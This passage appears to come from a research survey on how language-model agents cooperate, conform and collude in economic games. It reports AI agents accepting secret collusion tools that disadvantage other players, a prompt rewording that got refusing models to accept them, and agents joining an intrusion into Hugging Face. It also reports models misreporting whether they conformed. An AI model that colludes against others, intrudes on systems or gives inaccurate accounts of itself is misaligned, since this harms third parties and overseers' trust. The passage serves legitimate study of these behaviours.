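| Competitive | −1 to −0.21 | 0% | 101 | 34.7 |
| Individualistic | −0.21 to 0.41 | 40% | 165 | 9.1 |
| Prosocial | 0.41 to 1.55 | 90% | 221 | 4.9 |
| Altruistic | above 1.55 | 80% | 182 | 3.0 |

Groups without a leader caught 118 and never lasted six rounds. Under a competitive leader, the lake usually collapsed in the first round. The leader took about a third of the fish, so the other seven agents must have taken most of the rest, even though their prompts were neutral.

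In an average round, altruistic leaders took less than half of the 6.25 units that an agent could catch without shrinking the stock. Their groups caught less than those under prosocial leaders, possibly because fish left in a full lake benefit no one. The gap is uncertain, with only ten runs each, but groups under prosocial leaders also caught more when the prompt allowed deception (197 versus 192) and when the groups had twenty agents using GPT-4.1 (173 versus 137).

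When several candidates ran for leader, the other agents mostly voted for prosocial and altruistic ones. Across all models, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more than groups without leaders and lasted more than twice as long.

The table also shows that the models did not calculate with their angles. In a group of eight, an agent at 57° gives each of the others a weight of 0.22, about half the 0.43 that restraint requires when nobody expects retaliation, but prosocial leaders still held back. They may have considered later rounds or responded to the description of a prosocial person rather than to the number.

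### Games against a copy

An agent could also cooperate because it expects its counterpart to think as it does. Long and Teplica (2025) tested this in *The AI in the Mirror* with a 20-round public-goods game. Each of two players received 10 points a round and chose how many to contribute, and the experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6. A contributed point returns 0.8 to each player, so the giver loses 0.2. Contributing is therefore worthwhile for an altruist with α of at least 0.25 and for homo moralis with κ of at least 0.25.

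A player that is certain its partner will make the same choice gains 0.6 from every point it contributes, because it also receives 0.8 from its partner's point. Even a selfish player with this belief should therefore contribute everything. Homo moralis makes the same calculation at κ = 1, but here the calculation depends on a belief about the partner and requires no moral preference.

Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves. In the first two studies this was untrue, since GPT-4o actually played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when it believed that it was playing itself:

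| Model | Study 1, both told to value the group | Study 1, both told to be selfish | Study 2, both told to value the group | Study 2, both told to be selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | +3.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | +3.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +2.0 | +0.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | +2.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

In the first study, selfish models became more generous towards a supposed copy, as the calculation suggests. But models told to value the group became less generous, perhaps because they expected their copy to defect. Most of the effect disappeared in the second study, when Long and Teplica reworded the prompts and stopped reminding the models of the opponent's name each round or asking for reasoning before each move. The reminders may have mattered, since Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on them and once complained of the "SEVENTH reminder".

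A third study used four real copies of each model. Contributing is harder to justify in larger groups, because each contributed point returns only 0.4 to the contributor and the threshold for an altruist doubles to α = 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4 with the group-minded prompt contributed up to 2.5 points more per round when told it was playing copies of itself, the reverse of its earlier behaviour. With the selfish prompt, Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more, while Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Telling agents that they face copies of themselves is therefore an unreliable way to get cooperation.

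### How altruism can keep a group stuck

Agents that weigh everyone's payoffs can end up worse off than selfish ones. Congestion games describe users of roads, networks or machines that slow down as more users arrive. *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2010) shows that when delays grow in proportion to the number of users, the total delay in the worst equilibrium among selfish players can be up to 2.5 times the minimum. If each player counts the others' delays as much as its own, the total can be up to 3 times the minimum.

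For example, suppose two warehouse robots each have a short route and a long one. Each robot's short route uses an aisle that is also on the other robot's long route. Passing through an aisle takes 10 minutes if one robot uses it and 20 if both do. The long routes take an extra 15 minutes.

| First robot, second robot | First robot's time | Second robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| Short, short | 10 | 10 |
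| Short, long | 20 | 35 |
| Long, short | 35 | 20 |
| Long, long | 25 | 25 |

Selfish robots always take the short routes, since each saves time that way whatever the other does. Suppose instead that both robots are altruists and happen to be on the long routes. Switching would save a robot 5 minutes but delay the other by 10, so a robot with α above 0.5 stays on its long route. Both robots then take 25 minutes instead of 10 because each avoids delaying the other.

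The short routes remain an equilibrium for altruists, so altruism makes the bad outcome possible but not certain. If both robots are on the long routes, one message proposing that both switch would get them out. Homo moralis would leave the long route at any κ, because it also considers how long it would take if both robots switched. Caragiannis and colleagues also found that some altruism improves the worst equilibrium in games where identical users spread themselves over a set of machines. Designers who make agents weigh others' delays should therefore check which equilibrium the agents reach.

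### Regard for one partner only

In all these games, the altruist gives weight to every other player's payoff. An agent that gives weight only to a partner's payoff can treat everyone else more harshly than a selfish agent would. Suppose an agent in Cleanup can freeze an outsider for a while, leaving two apples for the agent and its partner to split evenly. A selfish agent values this at one apple, and an agent that weighs its partner's payoff equally with its own values it at two. An agent that weighs all players' payoffs equally values it at zero, because the outsider loses the same two apples.

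Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, studied pairs of this kind. Four language models played a text version of Cleanup in which a player can zap a neighbour and freeze it for five steps. Partway through the series of 20 games, the experimenters offered a player a secret tool to share with a partner of its choice. One tool was a private message channel, and the other gave strategic hints to the two partners only. In the standard offer, the experimenters told the player that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. The offer took effect only if the chosen partner also agreed.

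Each partner's reward still depended only on its own apples, so its objective gave no weight to the other partner's payoff. The tools let the partners act as if it did. Zeng and Rudzicz measured the result with an index that equals 1 when all four players earn the same and 0.5 when two players split everything equally between them. The index ended at 0.937 in games without tools, 0.670 with the private channel and 0.786 with the hints.

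If all the inequality lay between the pair and the two outsiders, an index of 0.670 would mean each partner earned about five times as much as each outsider. The ratio would be 2.5 with the hints and 1.3 without tools. These totals include games played before the tools arrived, so the gap afterwards was probably larger. The channel arrived in game 5 and the hints in game 10, which may explain part of the difference between their ratios.

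The two outsiders' scores almost stopped growing, and they nearly stopped cleaning and zapping, while the partners went on earning. Freezing could explain this. A game has 30 steps, so six well-timed zaps keep one player frozen throughout, and the partners could keep both outsiders frozen with 12 of their 60 actions. The index cannot show whether the partners earned more than they would have without the alliance. But in Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game that Zeng and Rudzicz also tested, the private channel raised the partners' average score from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game, mainly because they stopped challenging each other's bluffs.

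Zeng and Rudzicz ran these games only with small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds, so stronger models might play differently. They made the offer itself to twelve models, and ten accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Removing the instruction to maximise points made no difference to the eight open models, but GPT-4.1 went from always accepting the hints to accepting them only 14% of the time.

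Two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every standard offer. When the offer dropped only the statement that the advantage was unfair, Claude still refused both tools, while Qwen refused the channel but accepted the hints 86% of the time. Claude also turned down fair tools open to every player. But when a neutral description left out the adversarial language as well, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hints about half the time, and Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Someone who wants agents to form such an alliance has no reason to tell them it is unfair.

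Refusals still protected the outsiders in some cases. GPT-4.1 accepted every standard offer of the hints, but it chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time and Claude turned it down, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's attempts led to an alliance.

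## Conformity in groups of language models

Agents in a fishery affect one another through the fish they leave behind, but agents can also influence one another by example. A group can end up acting alike even when no agent's choice changes another's payoff. Suppose ten shopping assistants all recommend the same kettle. They may benefit from agreeing, as drivers do from keeping to the same side of the road. Each may have taken the others' choices as evidence that the kettle is good. Or they may run on the same language model and have picked the kettle separately, because shared training gave them the same preferences.

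If the assistants agree only because of shared training, they are not conforming. An experimenter can test this by changing the recommendations an assistant sees from the others. If it recommends the kettle whatever the others recommend, training is the likely explanation. If it follows them, the experimenter can tell it that the others chose at random. An assistant that was treating their choices as evidence should then ignore them, but one that is rewarded for agreeing should still follow.

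### A taste for matching

Suppose each agent has to choose a number x, such as a price or a forecast. It has its own estimate of the right number, which economists call its signal, and it minimises

(x − own signal)² + λ(x − group average)²

where λ (lambda) is the weight on matching the group. In a large group, a single agent barely moves the average, so its best choice is

x = (own signal + λ · group average) / (1 + λ)

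At λ = 4, the agent weights its own signal by one fifth and the group by four fifths. Under the formula, the average choice equals the average signal, so matching doesn't bias the group. But it shrinks the spread of choices to 1/(1 + λ) of the spread of signals. At λ = 4, agents whose estimates range from 40 to 60 around an average of 50 make choices between 48 and 52. Someone who saw only the choices would think the agents' estimates were five times as close together as they are.

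This agent counts only its own payoff, since λ multiplies its distance from the others' choices, not their payoffs. Adding a weight α on their payoffs would change almost nothing in a large group, because when the agent raises its number, the average rises slightly, which helps the agents above the average as much as it hurts those below.

Now suppose that 10% of the agents always choose 1, and that the signals of the rest average 0. Without matching, the group average is 0.10. At λ = 4, the ordinary agents choose on average 0.8 times the group average, so

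group average = 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.8 · group average

which gives about 0.36. The fixed agents have more than three times the influence that their numbers suggest, because the ordinary agents follow one another as well as the fixed agents. A sixth of the group could pull the average to 0.5, which would take half the group without matching. If the fixed agents leave, the average returns to 0, because every ordinary agent still gives some weight to its own signal.

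An agent that cares only about being right can follow the same formula. If it sees six independent estimates, each as good as its own, it should weight all seven equally, which means λ = 6. If the other six agents all copied one estimate, it should count their estimates as one, and λ falls to 1.

Following the group can be sensible even for a confident agent. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the answer is A, but six others say B, and each of them is right 70% of the time. If they judged independently, their agreement favours B by (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 161 to 1. That outweighs the agent's odds of 99 to 1, so it should switch. If instead five of them copied the sixth, their agreement favours B by only 2.3 to 1, and the agent should keep its answer. Six copies of one language model may be closer to the second case, because their shared training leads them to make the same mistakes.

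### Asch's lines, shown to language models

The psychologist Solomon Asch tested conformity in 1951 by asking people to compare the lengths of lines. In each group of eight, seven were actors who gave wrong answers. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the real participant made errors 2.8% of the time when one person disagreed, 12.8% with two and 33.3% with three. Larger majorities had no further effect.

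In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) adapted the test for twelve open models that can read images. They showed each model a reference line and asked whether line A or line B matched it. Other versions used coloured squares or boxes of dots. They kept only images that the model always classified correctly on its own. They then added wrong answers from other supposed participants to the prompt and measured the probability that the model assigned to the wrong letter.

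All twelve models conformed. For most of them, the probability of a wrong answer rose as the group grew, in some cases almost to 100%. For a few, it levelled off after three or four wrong answers, as it does for people. Conformity fell sharply when even a fifth of the other participants answered correctly, and it almost disappeared when half did.

The prompt offered no reward for agreeing, and the models had answered correctly when alone, so they conformed either because they drew inferences from the others' answers or because they had picked up a habit of agreeing in training. Some of the results suggest inference. The models conformed more when the images were harder to judge, and more when the other participants were described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots". But a model that weighed evidence should also have conformed less when it was more confident, and confidence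 had no consistent effect.

Other results look more like a habit. Most models conformed more when the prompt stated that the other participants would see their answer, although this gives no information about the lines. They also conformed more to members of their own group, even when only an arbitrary letter defined the group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites a similar result in people, from a 1990 version of Asch's test in which public conformity was 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and 8% when it did not.

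*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found almost no conformity in a similar test. Two Llama models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B kept to the correct answer when a unanimous majority gave a wrong one. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, gpt-oss-120B began to reproduce its famous result, but the Llama models still didn't conform. A model can therefore conform because it has learned how participants in this experiment are supposed to behave. Some of the models Bellina and colleagues tested may have recognised the set-up without its name, though the colour and dot versions look less like the original.

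These tests covered open models. The newest commercial models are harder to measure because researchers cannot read their probabilities directly, so *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) put each question to a model 100 times. An answer with a true probability of 3% still has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 100 trials.

### Peers with a track record

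*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested eleven language models on 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly reasoning problems. Each model answered alone, and then again after seeing scripted answers from six other agents. In some versions, the model also saw five earlier rounds in which the six had all been right or all been wrong, without being told which.

The table shows how often the largest model of each family gave a wrong answer to a question that it had answered correctly alone:

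| Model | Peers wrong, no earlier rounds | Peers wrong, after being right | Peers right, after being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

A model that changes some of its answers when asked twice would also score above zero, so not all of this is social influence. But four of the five models were more persuaded by their peers' wrong answers when the peers had a good record, as expected if the models were making inferences from those answers.

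Weng and colleagues misleadingly count the last column as conformity too. The peers gave the correct answer there, so a model that copied them would have been right. Instead, the earlier rounds often led the models to drop an answer that they could find alone and that the whole group now supported. The models may have distrusted peers with a bad record, or a long series of wrong answers in the prompt may have made another wrong answer more likely.

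The smallest Qwen2 model kept its correct answer in both versions with earlier rounds 20% of the time, and the largest did so 58% of the time. Asking a model whether it had conformed was not a reliable test. In a sample of answers that had changed under the group's influence, Llama3-70B reported conforming in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260.

### Conventions and committed minorities

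*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) rewarded models for agreeing, which neither of those experiments did. It used a naming game played by a group of 24 copies of the same model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and the prompt did not mention a wider group.

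Agents that picked at random would lose 35 points per encounter on average. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds, after which each agent earned 100 points per encounter. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The payoff explains why the agents agreed, but not which letter they agreed on. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A because their shared training had led nearly every agent to prefer it from the start.

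Groups also developed preferences that their members did not show when tested alone. When Llama 3.1 agents had to choose between Q and M, they first chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. By the third encounter, they chose it 56% of the time, a shift that a developer who checked only first choices would have missed. The shift came from how agents reacted to failing to match. Agents that had played M and then Q, and had met the other letter both times, chose M next in 85% of cases, while agents that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next in only 45%.

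Once groups had agreed on a letter, the researchers added agents that always used the other one. In earlier experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. For the language models, the minority needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was established. The lowest threshold, for Llama 3, was a single agent in a group of 48.

For comparison, if agents always chose the letter that most of their last five partners had used, a committed minority of about 17% would eventually win over a large population. With a memory of three encounters, which the Llama 3 agents had, 11% would be enough. The 2% threshold therefore suggests that the Llama 3 agents strongly preferred the new letter. The Llama 2 agents, whose threshold was 67%, showed the opposite preference. They kept using the old letter even when most others used the new one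 and switching would have earned them more.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may know the game from their training data and reproduce its usual outcome. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that knowing the game would not help an agent choose a letter, because all letters have the same payoff. They add that models reproducing a known outcome would have kept their convention when a minority challenged it. Both points are persuasive, but the habit of repeating a letter after a success may still come from training, and Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that it would be natural for a model to infer this.

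### How a group gets stuck

In the model of matching, a group recovers once the fixed agents leave. A group that chooses between two options may not. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of 50 copies of one model, each supporting one of two opinions. At each step, one agent saw the others' opinions and stated its own. It had no memory and no reward for agreeing. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion nearly always fitted the curve

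P = ½ · {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here m is the first opinion's lead, from −1 if nobody supports it to 1 if everybody does, and tanh is an S-shaped function. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority and h measures the leaning all the copies share, so the curve separates conformity from the effect of shared training.

Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. An agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. But if nearly all the agents start out supporting the second opinion, support for it can stay at about 96% for a very long time, even though each agent leans toward the first. If h is above 0.27, that leaning is strong enough to shift the majority to the first opinion.

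With Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs could get stuck in this way, compared with about 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. When De Marzo and colleagues added agents that never changed their minds and later removed them, some groups kept the opinion those agents had imposed. Others recovered, including groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels, which always returned to renewable energy.

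The agents in this experiment exchanged no arguments, so it shows the effect of conformity alone, not how a real discussion would end. An earlier study by some of the same researchers used random letters instead of opinions. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that groups of 50 agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always reached agreement, while groups running the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. More capable models therefore followed the majority more closely in that study, whereas larger models were more independent in the test with reasoning questions. The two findings are compatible if capable models follow a majority when any answer will do and resist it when they can work out the right one.

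*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI evaluation joined an intrusion into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and that some refused. These numbers alone cannot show whether the agents followed one another or made the same decision separately because they had similar training and tasks.

### Conformity without collusion

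Conforming sellers can keep a price high without the gain and the threat that tacit collusion depends on, and without caring about one another's profits. Suppose that a tenth of the sellers in the pricing experiments' market always charge the monopoly price of 1.92, and the rest would charge the Nash price of 1.47 on their own judgement. With λ = 4, conformity raises the average price from 1.52 to 1.63. Two sellers competing for a single round would also charge 1.63 if each valued the other's profit about a third as much as its own.

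Sellers who follow the majority when choosing between a high and a low price can also get stuck on one price. If they all started with the high price when costs were high, they might keep it after costs fall, even though most of them would choose the low price if they saw an even split. A convention is even harder to leave if the group punishes those who break it, for example by refusing to trade with them, because members then gain by conforming.

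Buyers can end up paying too much whether sellers collude or conform, but conformity can just as easily keep a price too low, which hurts the sellers, or spread an error that hurts everyone. Collusion and conformity also need different remedies. Banning agreements or threats does not stop sellers who only copy one another. A few sellers who steadily charge less can bring the price down, though, because the others will follow them and have no plan to restore the old price.

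### Coordination and independent judgement

Conformity clearly helps when agents need to agree and the options are equally good, as in the naming game. It can also help an agent get more answers right. Weng and colleagues ran a version in which the six peers gave correct answers, so we can compare how often a model adopted a right answer it had missed with how often it abandoned a right answer it already had. The last column shows how accurate the group must be for following it to improve the model's accuracy. We calculated this by assuming that the model is right on 60% of questions when alone, that it keeps a right answer when the group agrees with it, and that the group's mistakes are unrelated to its own.

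| Model | Takes up a right answer it had missed | Gives up a right answer for a wrong one | Group accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 98.7% | 95.3% | 59% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 32.3% | 35.3% | 62% |
| Qwen2-72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 44% |
| Llama3-70B | 35.9% | 14.7% | 38% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 34% |

Qwen2-7B adopts almost every answer the group gives, so it is about as accurate as the group. The three largest models adopt right answers two to three times as readily as wrong ones. They could therefore benefit even from a group that is less accurate than they are, provided it makes different mistakes, but they would benefit much less from a group of copies of themselves.

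A group that conforms loses the advantage of having many judges. If 25 agents are each right 60% of the time and judge independently, a majority vote is right about 85% of the time. If they all copy the first one to answer, the group is right only 60% of the time. The same is true if they never see one another's answers but always make the same mistakes. Hiding the answers therefore prevents copying, but avoiding shared mistakes requires agents that make different errors, perhaps ones built on differently trained models.

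Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, suggest that a prediction market run by agents could delay showing each agent the others' bets, so that each forms its own view first. The paper cites evidence that language models change their choices when they are unsure and their peers seem very confident. A delay makes less sense when a group only needs to agree on a file format, because any format will do and seeing the others' choices speeds up agreement.

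Prompts can also make a model more independent, though not reliably. When Weng and colleagues asked Llama3-70B to double-check its answers, it adopted a wrong answer from previously reliable peers 23% of the time instead of 44%. For Qwen2-72B, the same request raised the rate from 31% to 45%, because the model often switched to the majority's answer when double-checking. Replacing the standard system prompt with one that encouraged independent thinking helped both models.

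Who talks to whom also affects conformity. Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, let ten agents running Claude 2.1 choose their own conversation partners for 30 rounds. When pairs talked frequently, their conversations moved away from the group's usual topics, while the conversations of pairs that rarely talked became more like everyone else's. Agents that mostly talk in small circles may therefore keep more variety than agents that all see the same list of opinions, although variety in conversation does not guarantee that their errors differ.

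## Preferences shaped by evolution and objectives chosen by developers

In most experiments so far, either a researcher set the weight that each agent gave to the others' payoffs, or training produced a weight that nobody chose, as with GPT-4o's tendency to cooperate too much. Companies that compete through agents have reasons to prefer some weights to others. They will replace an agent that earns too little, and developers will change the next version. Economists studied both processes long before AI agents existed, asking which preferences survive when successful ones spread and which objective an owner should give a manager.

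### Selection among hidden preferences

The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari set out the usual method in 1992. Each individual acquires a preference from its parents or by imitation. The preference guides its choices, the choices bring it a material payoff, and preferences that bring higher payoffs spread. An altruist may be content with a choice that helps someone else, but whether altruism spreads depends only on the altruist's own material payoff. A preference is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has it, rare newcomers with a different one earn less.

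Suppose that individuals meet in pairs and each can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other 3. If the pairs form at random, givers and non-givers are equally likely to meet a giver, so both receive the same amount on average. Givers also lose 1 each time, so on average they end up 1 behind. Selfishness takes over, even though two givers earn 2 each and two selfish individuals earn nothing.

The same happens in a wide range of games. In their 2018 survey, Alger and Weibull conclude that selection favours selfishness when preferences are private, the population is large and pairs form at random. Nobody can react to a preference they cannot see, and newcomers with a different preference are so rare that they almost never meet one another. The new preference therefore changes only the newcomer's own action, and no action earns more than the one a selfish individual would choose. Alger notes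 that the result can fail in small populations, because even one newcomer changes what the others should expect from a partner.

Now suppose that givers meet givers more often than non-givers do. Assortment, σ, is the difference between the two probabilities. If a giver meets another giver 70% of the time and a non-giver meets one 20% of the time, σ is 0.5. On average, givers receive 3σ more than non-givers and give up 1 more, so giving survives if σ is above 1/3. The biologist William Hamilton published this condition in 1964 for relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. His rule is that helping spreads when relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. The condition is more complicated when costs and benefits do not simply add up. Matthijs van Veelen published a general version in 2025, and AlphaGalileo's *The science of sacrifice* reports his conclusion that evolution can produce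 cooperation in many ways, depending on the details of each case.

Hamilton's rule concerns one kind of act. In 2013, Alger and Weibull asked which preference would survive if newcomers could have almost any preference at all. Their answer was homo moralis with κ = σ. To see why, take a rare newcomer that does x while everyone else does y. It meets its own kind with probability σ, so it earns on average

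(1 − σ) · π(x, y) + σ · π(x, x)

which is exactly what homo moralis maximises when κ = σ. A population of such moralists is already doing whatever would pay a newcomer best, and a newcomer can at most equal them. In the donation game, homo moralis gives when κ is above 1/3, in line with Hamilton's rule. With random matching σ is 0, and homo moralis becomes the ordinary selfish agent.

Alger and Weibull take σ as given and mention several reasons why it may be positive, such as a tendency to deal with relatives, neighbours or people of the same religion. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), sorting arises because individuals choose their partners. The types that prevail are "parochial efficient", meaning that they seek out their own kind and do what is best for the pair. Even when individuals see only a rough label instead of a partner's preferences, every stable outcome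 pairs them with partners who carry the same label. This kind of morality is less appealing because it gives outsiders nothing. It may also describe AI agents that can see which company's model a trading partner runs on.

### The dispute over homo moralis

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, gave a counterexample to the theorem. Two people contribute x and y to a joint project, and the first one's payoff is

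2^1.75 · (x⁴ + y⁴)^(1/4) − x²

The project's result depends more on the larger contribution than on the smaller one. With σ = 0.5, two moralists contribute 1.5 each and earn 3.75. A newcomer that tosses a coin to contribute either 1.45 or 1.55 earns 3.75124. When two newcomers meet, half the time one contributes 1.55 and the other 1.45, which produces more than two contributions of 1.5. Homo moralis misses this gain because it considers only cases where both people do the same thing.

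The newcomer's advantage is only about 0.03%, but stability requires that newcomers earn less. Akdeniz and colleagues call the failure relatively minor and propose to repair it by restricting newcomers to those with concave preferences. This excludes the newcomer in the example, because it likes 1.45 and 1.55 equally and 1.5 less. Their broader objection is that once people may randomise, ordinary altruists with α = σ are sometimes stable where homo moralis is not.

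Three years later, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen changed their diagnosis. In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (2023), they accept that the theorem holds but object to its definition of stability. The definition compares payoffs in every equilibrium in which all individuals of a type choose the same definite action. Some games have no such equilibrium, so there is nothing to compare and homo moralis automatically counts as stable.

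There are two ways to try to close this loophole. The first lets both types randomise but leaves the moralist's reasoning as it is. If we replace the 4s in the formula above with 5s (and adjust the constant to match), moralists still contribute 1.5, while altruists with α = 0.5 mix a higher and a lower amount. The altruists earn more whatever the proportions of the two types, and no other type can displace them. The second has the moralist ask which randomised strategy it would want everyone to use. No other type can displace this version of the moralist, but whatever it does in equilibrium is also an equilibrium for altruists with α = σ.

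Moralists still have one advantage over altruists when a population can coordinate on either of two conventions, one worth 1 to each person and the other worth 2. Altruists can stay with the worse convention indefinitely, like the robots that each kept to the long route. If σ is above 1/2, newcomers who follow the better convention do well enough with one another to take over from the altruists, whereas Homo moralis would already have switched to it.

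The dispute is therefore about games in which people do better by dividing the work or get stuck on a bad convention. In the Cournot market, altruists and moralists with the same weight produce the same quantity, so the dispute makes no difference there. All sides also agree that the weight should equal σ, and for most purposes the size of the weight matters more than which of the two formulas is used.

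Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that hidden preferences explain human morality, because people are better than other animals at working out what others want, and they behave morally towards unrelated strangers.

### Visible preferences as commitments

When others can see a preference, it can change what they do. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that being bound to a course of action can be an advantage if the other side knows about it. Güth and Yaari analysed a game in which players knew each other's preferences, and found that a taste for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel later showed that, when preferences are visible, players with some other preference can invade a selfish population in almost any game with smooth payoffs.

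Alger works through an example with two people who fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort x and the other y, the first earns

(10 − y/2) · x − x²

Two selfish people each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. If one of them is instead openly spiteful, with α = −0.5, the selfish partner expects more competition for the fish and cuts effort to 3.87. The spiteful person raises effort to 4.52 and earns 16.02, while the partner earns 14.98. The spiteful person gains only because the partner sees the spite and reduces effort. If the partner had stayed at 4, the spiteful person could have earned at most 16.

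Spite can therefore spread until everyone has the stable weight, which is −0.2 in this example. By then no one yields to anyone else, and each earns about 15.6, less than in the selfish population.

Altruism spreads in the same way when effort encourages effort. If a partner responds to hard work by working harder, an openly altruistic individual gains from the response. Alger suggests whale hunting in the Arctic as an activity of this kind and farming as one of the opposite kind, so families in different regions may have evolved different degrees of generosity. With payoffs of the form (m + k·y)·x − x², the stable weight under random matching is

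α = k / (2 − k)

where k shows how the partner's effort affects the return on one's own. It is −0.5 in the lake and positive in a team. If like also meets like, the stable weight moves above or below σ instead of above or below 0.

### Firms that choose their agents' weights

A firm that deploys an agent can choose the commitment. Economists call this strategic delegation, and they first studied it with human managers. John Vickers's *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985) showed that an owner can earn more profit by appointing a manager who does not simply maximise profit. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd modelled owners who pay managers for a mixture of profit and sales. In their model, owners reward sales to make managers more aggressive when firms compete in quantities, but penalise sales to make them less aggressive when firms set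 prices for differentiated goods.

The Cournot duopoly from earlier shows the logic with a weight on the rival's profit instead of a bonus for sales. Each firm openly gives its agent a weight, and the agents then choose quantities. If the second firm's agent has weight b, its best quantity is

q₂ = [1 − (1 + b) · q₁] / 2

The first firm cares only about its own profit. It wants a weight that makes its agent bring the most profitable quantity after allowing for this reply. If we substitute the reply into the first firm's profit, q₁ · (1 − q₁ − q₂), we get

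q₁ · [1 − (1 − b) · q₁] / 2

which is highest at q₁ = 1 / [2(1 − b)]. Two agents with the same weight α each bring 1/(3 + α), as before. The two quantities agree when

3 + α = 2 · (1 − α)

so α = −1/3. Each agent brings 0.375, and the price falls from 0.333 to 0.25.

Each firm gives its agent a small negative weight on the rival's profit so that the rival will produce less. Because both firms do this, neither gets the benefit. Each earns 0.094 instead of the 0.111 it would earn if neither could choose a weight, and consumer surplus rises from 0.222 to 0.281.

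With identical products, the firms can also settle on weights other than −1/3. If one firm chooses α = −1, the other does best by keeping its agent selfish, and neither then gains by changing its choice. The first firm earns 0.125 and the second 0.0625. The price is again 0.25, as it is in every equilibrium. If the products differ even slightly, the only equilibrium is the one with equal weights.

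The price also depends on the kind of incentive. If the firms paid their agents a bonus for each unit sold, as in Vickers's model, the price in this market would fall further, to 0.2. A spiteful agent reacts less to its rival's quantity than a selfish one does, so the rival gains less from trying to make it produce less. A bonus per unit doesn't change how strongly the agent reacts.

In the market with similar goods, each seller sells 1, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. A firm therefore wants its rival to charge more, and a selfish agent raises its own price by 0.25 for every 1 that its rival adds. Suppose one firm openly sets α = 0.26 and the other agent stays selfish. The first firm's price rises from 0.667 to 0.714, and its rival's rises to 0.678. Both profits rise from 0.444, the first firm's to 0.446 and its rival's to 0.460, so the first firm gains about an eighth as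 much as its rival.

Alger's formula applies with k = 0.5, because a firm that picks the best weight against a given rival solves the same problem as a newcomer trying to invade. Both firms choose α = +1/3 and charge 0.75. Each earns 0.469, and buyers pay 12.5% more than they would pay selfish firms. This weight also makes collusion easier by lowering the critical discount factor from 0.529 to 0.4.

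In one market, the owner's pursuit of profit produces agents that put negative weight on their rivals' payoffs, which benefits buyers. In the other, the same motive produces agents that put positive weight on those payoffs, which harms buyers.

All this requires rivals to see the weight and believe it. A hidden weight cannot influence the rival, so the firm does best with a selfish agent. Publishing the weight does little good if the firm can secretly change it. In the Cournot market, a firm that announced a weight of −1/3 could raise its profit by about 4% by running a selfish agent instead, if the rival kept its quantity at 0.375. A rival that expects this will ignore the announcement.

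### How a developer's choice differs from natural selection

Natural selection rewards whatever raises the carrier's own material payoff. A pricing agent's profit goes to the firm that uses it, and the developer that built the agent may earn something else again, such as a monthly fee. The weight therefore depends on whose income the person choosing it wants to raise. The Cournot market gives three answers:

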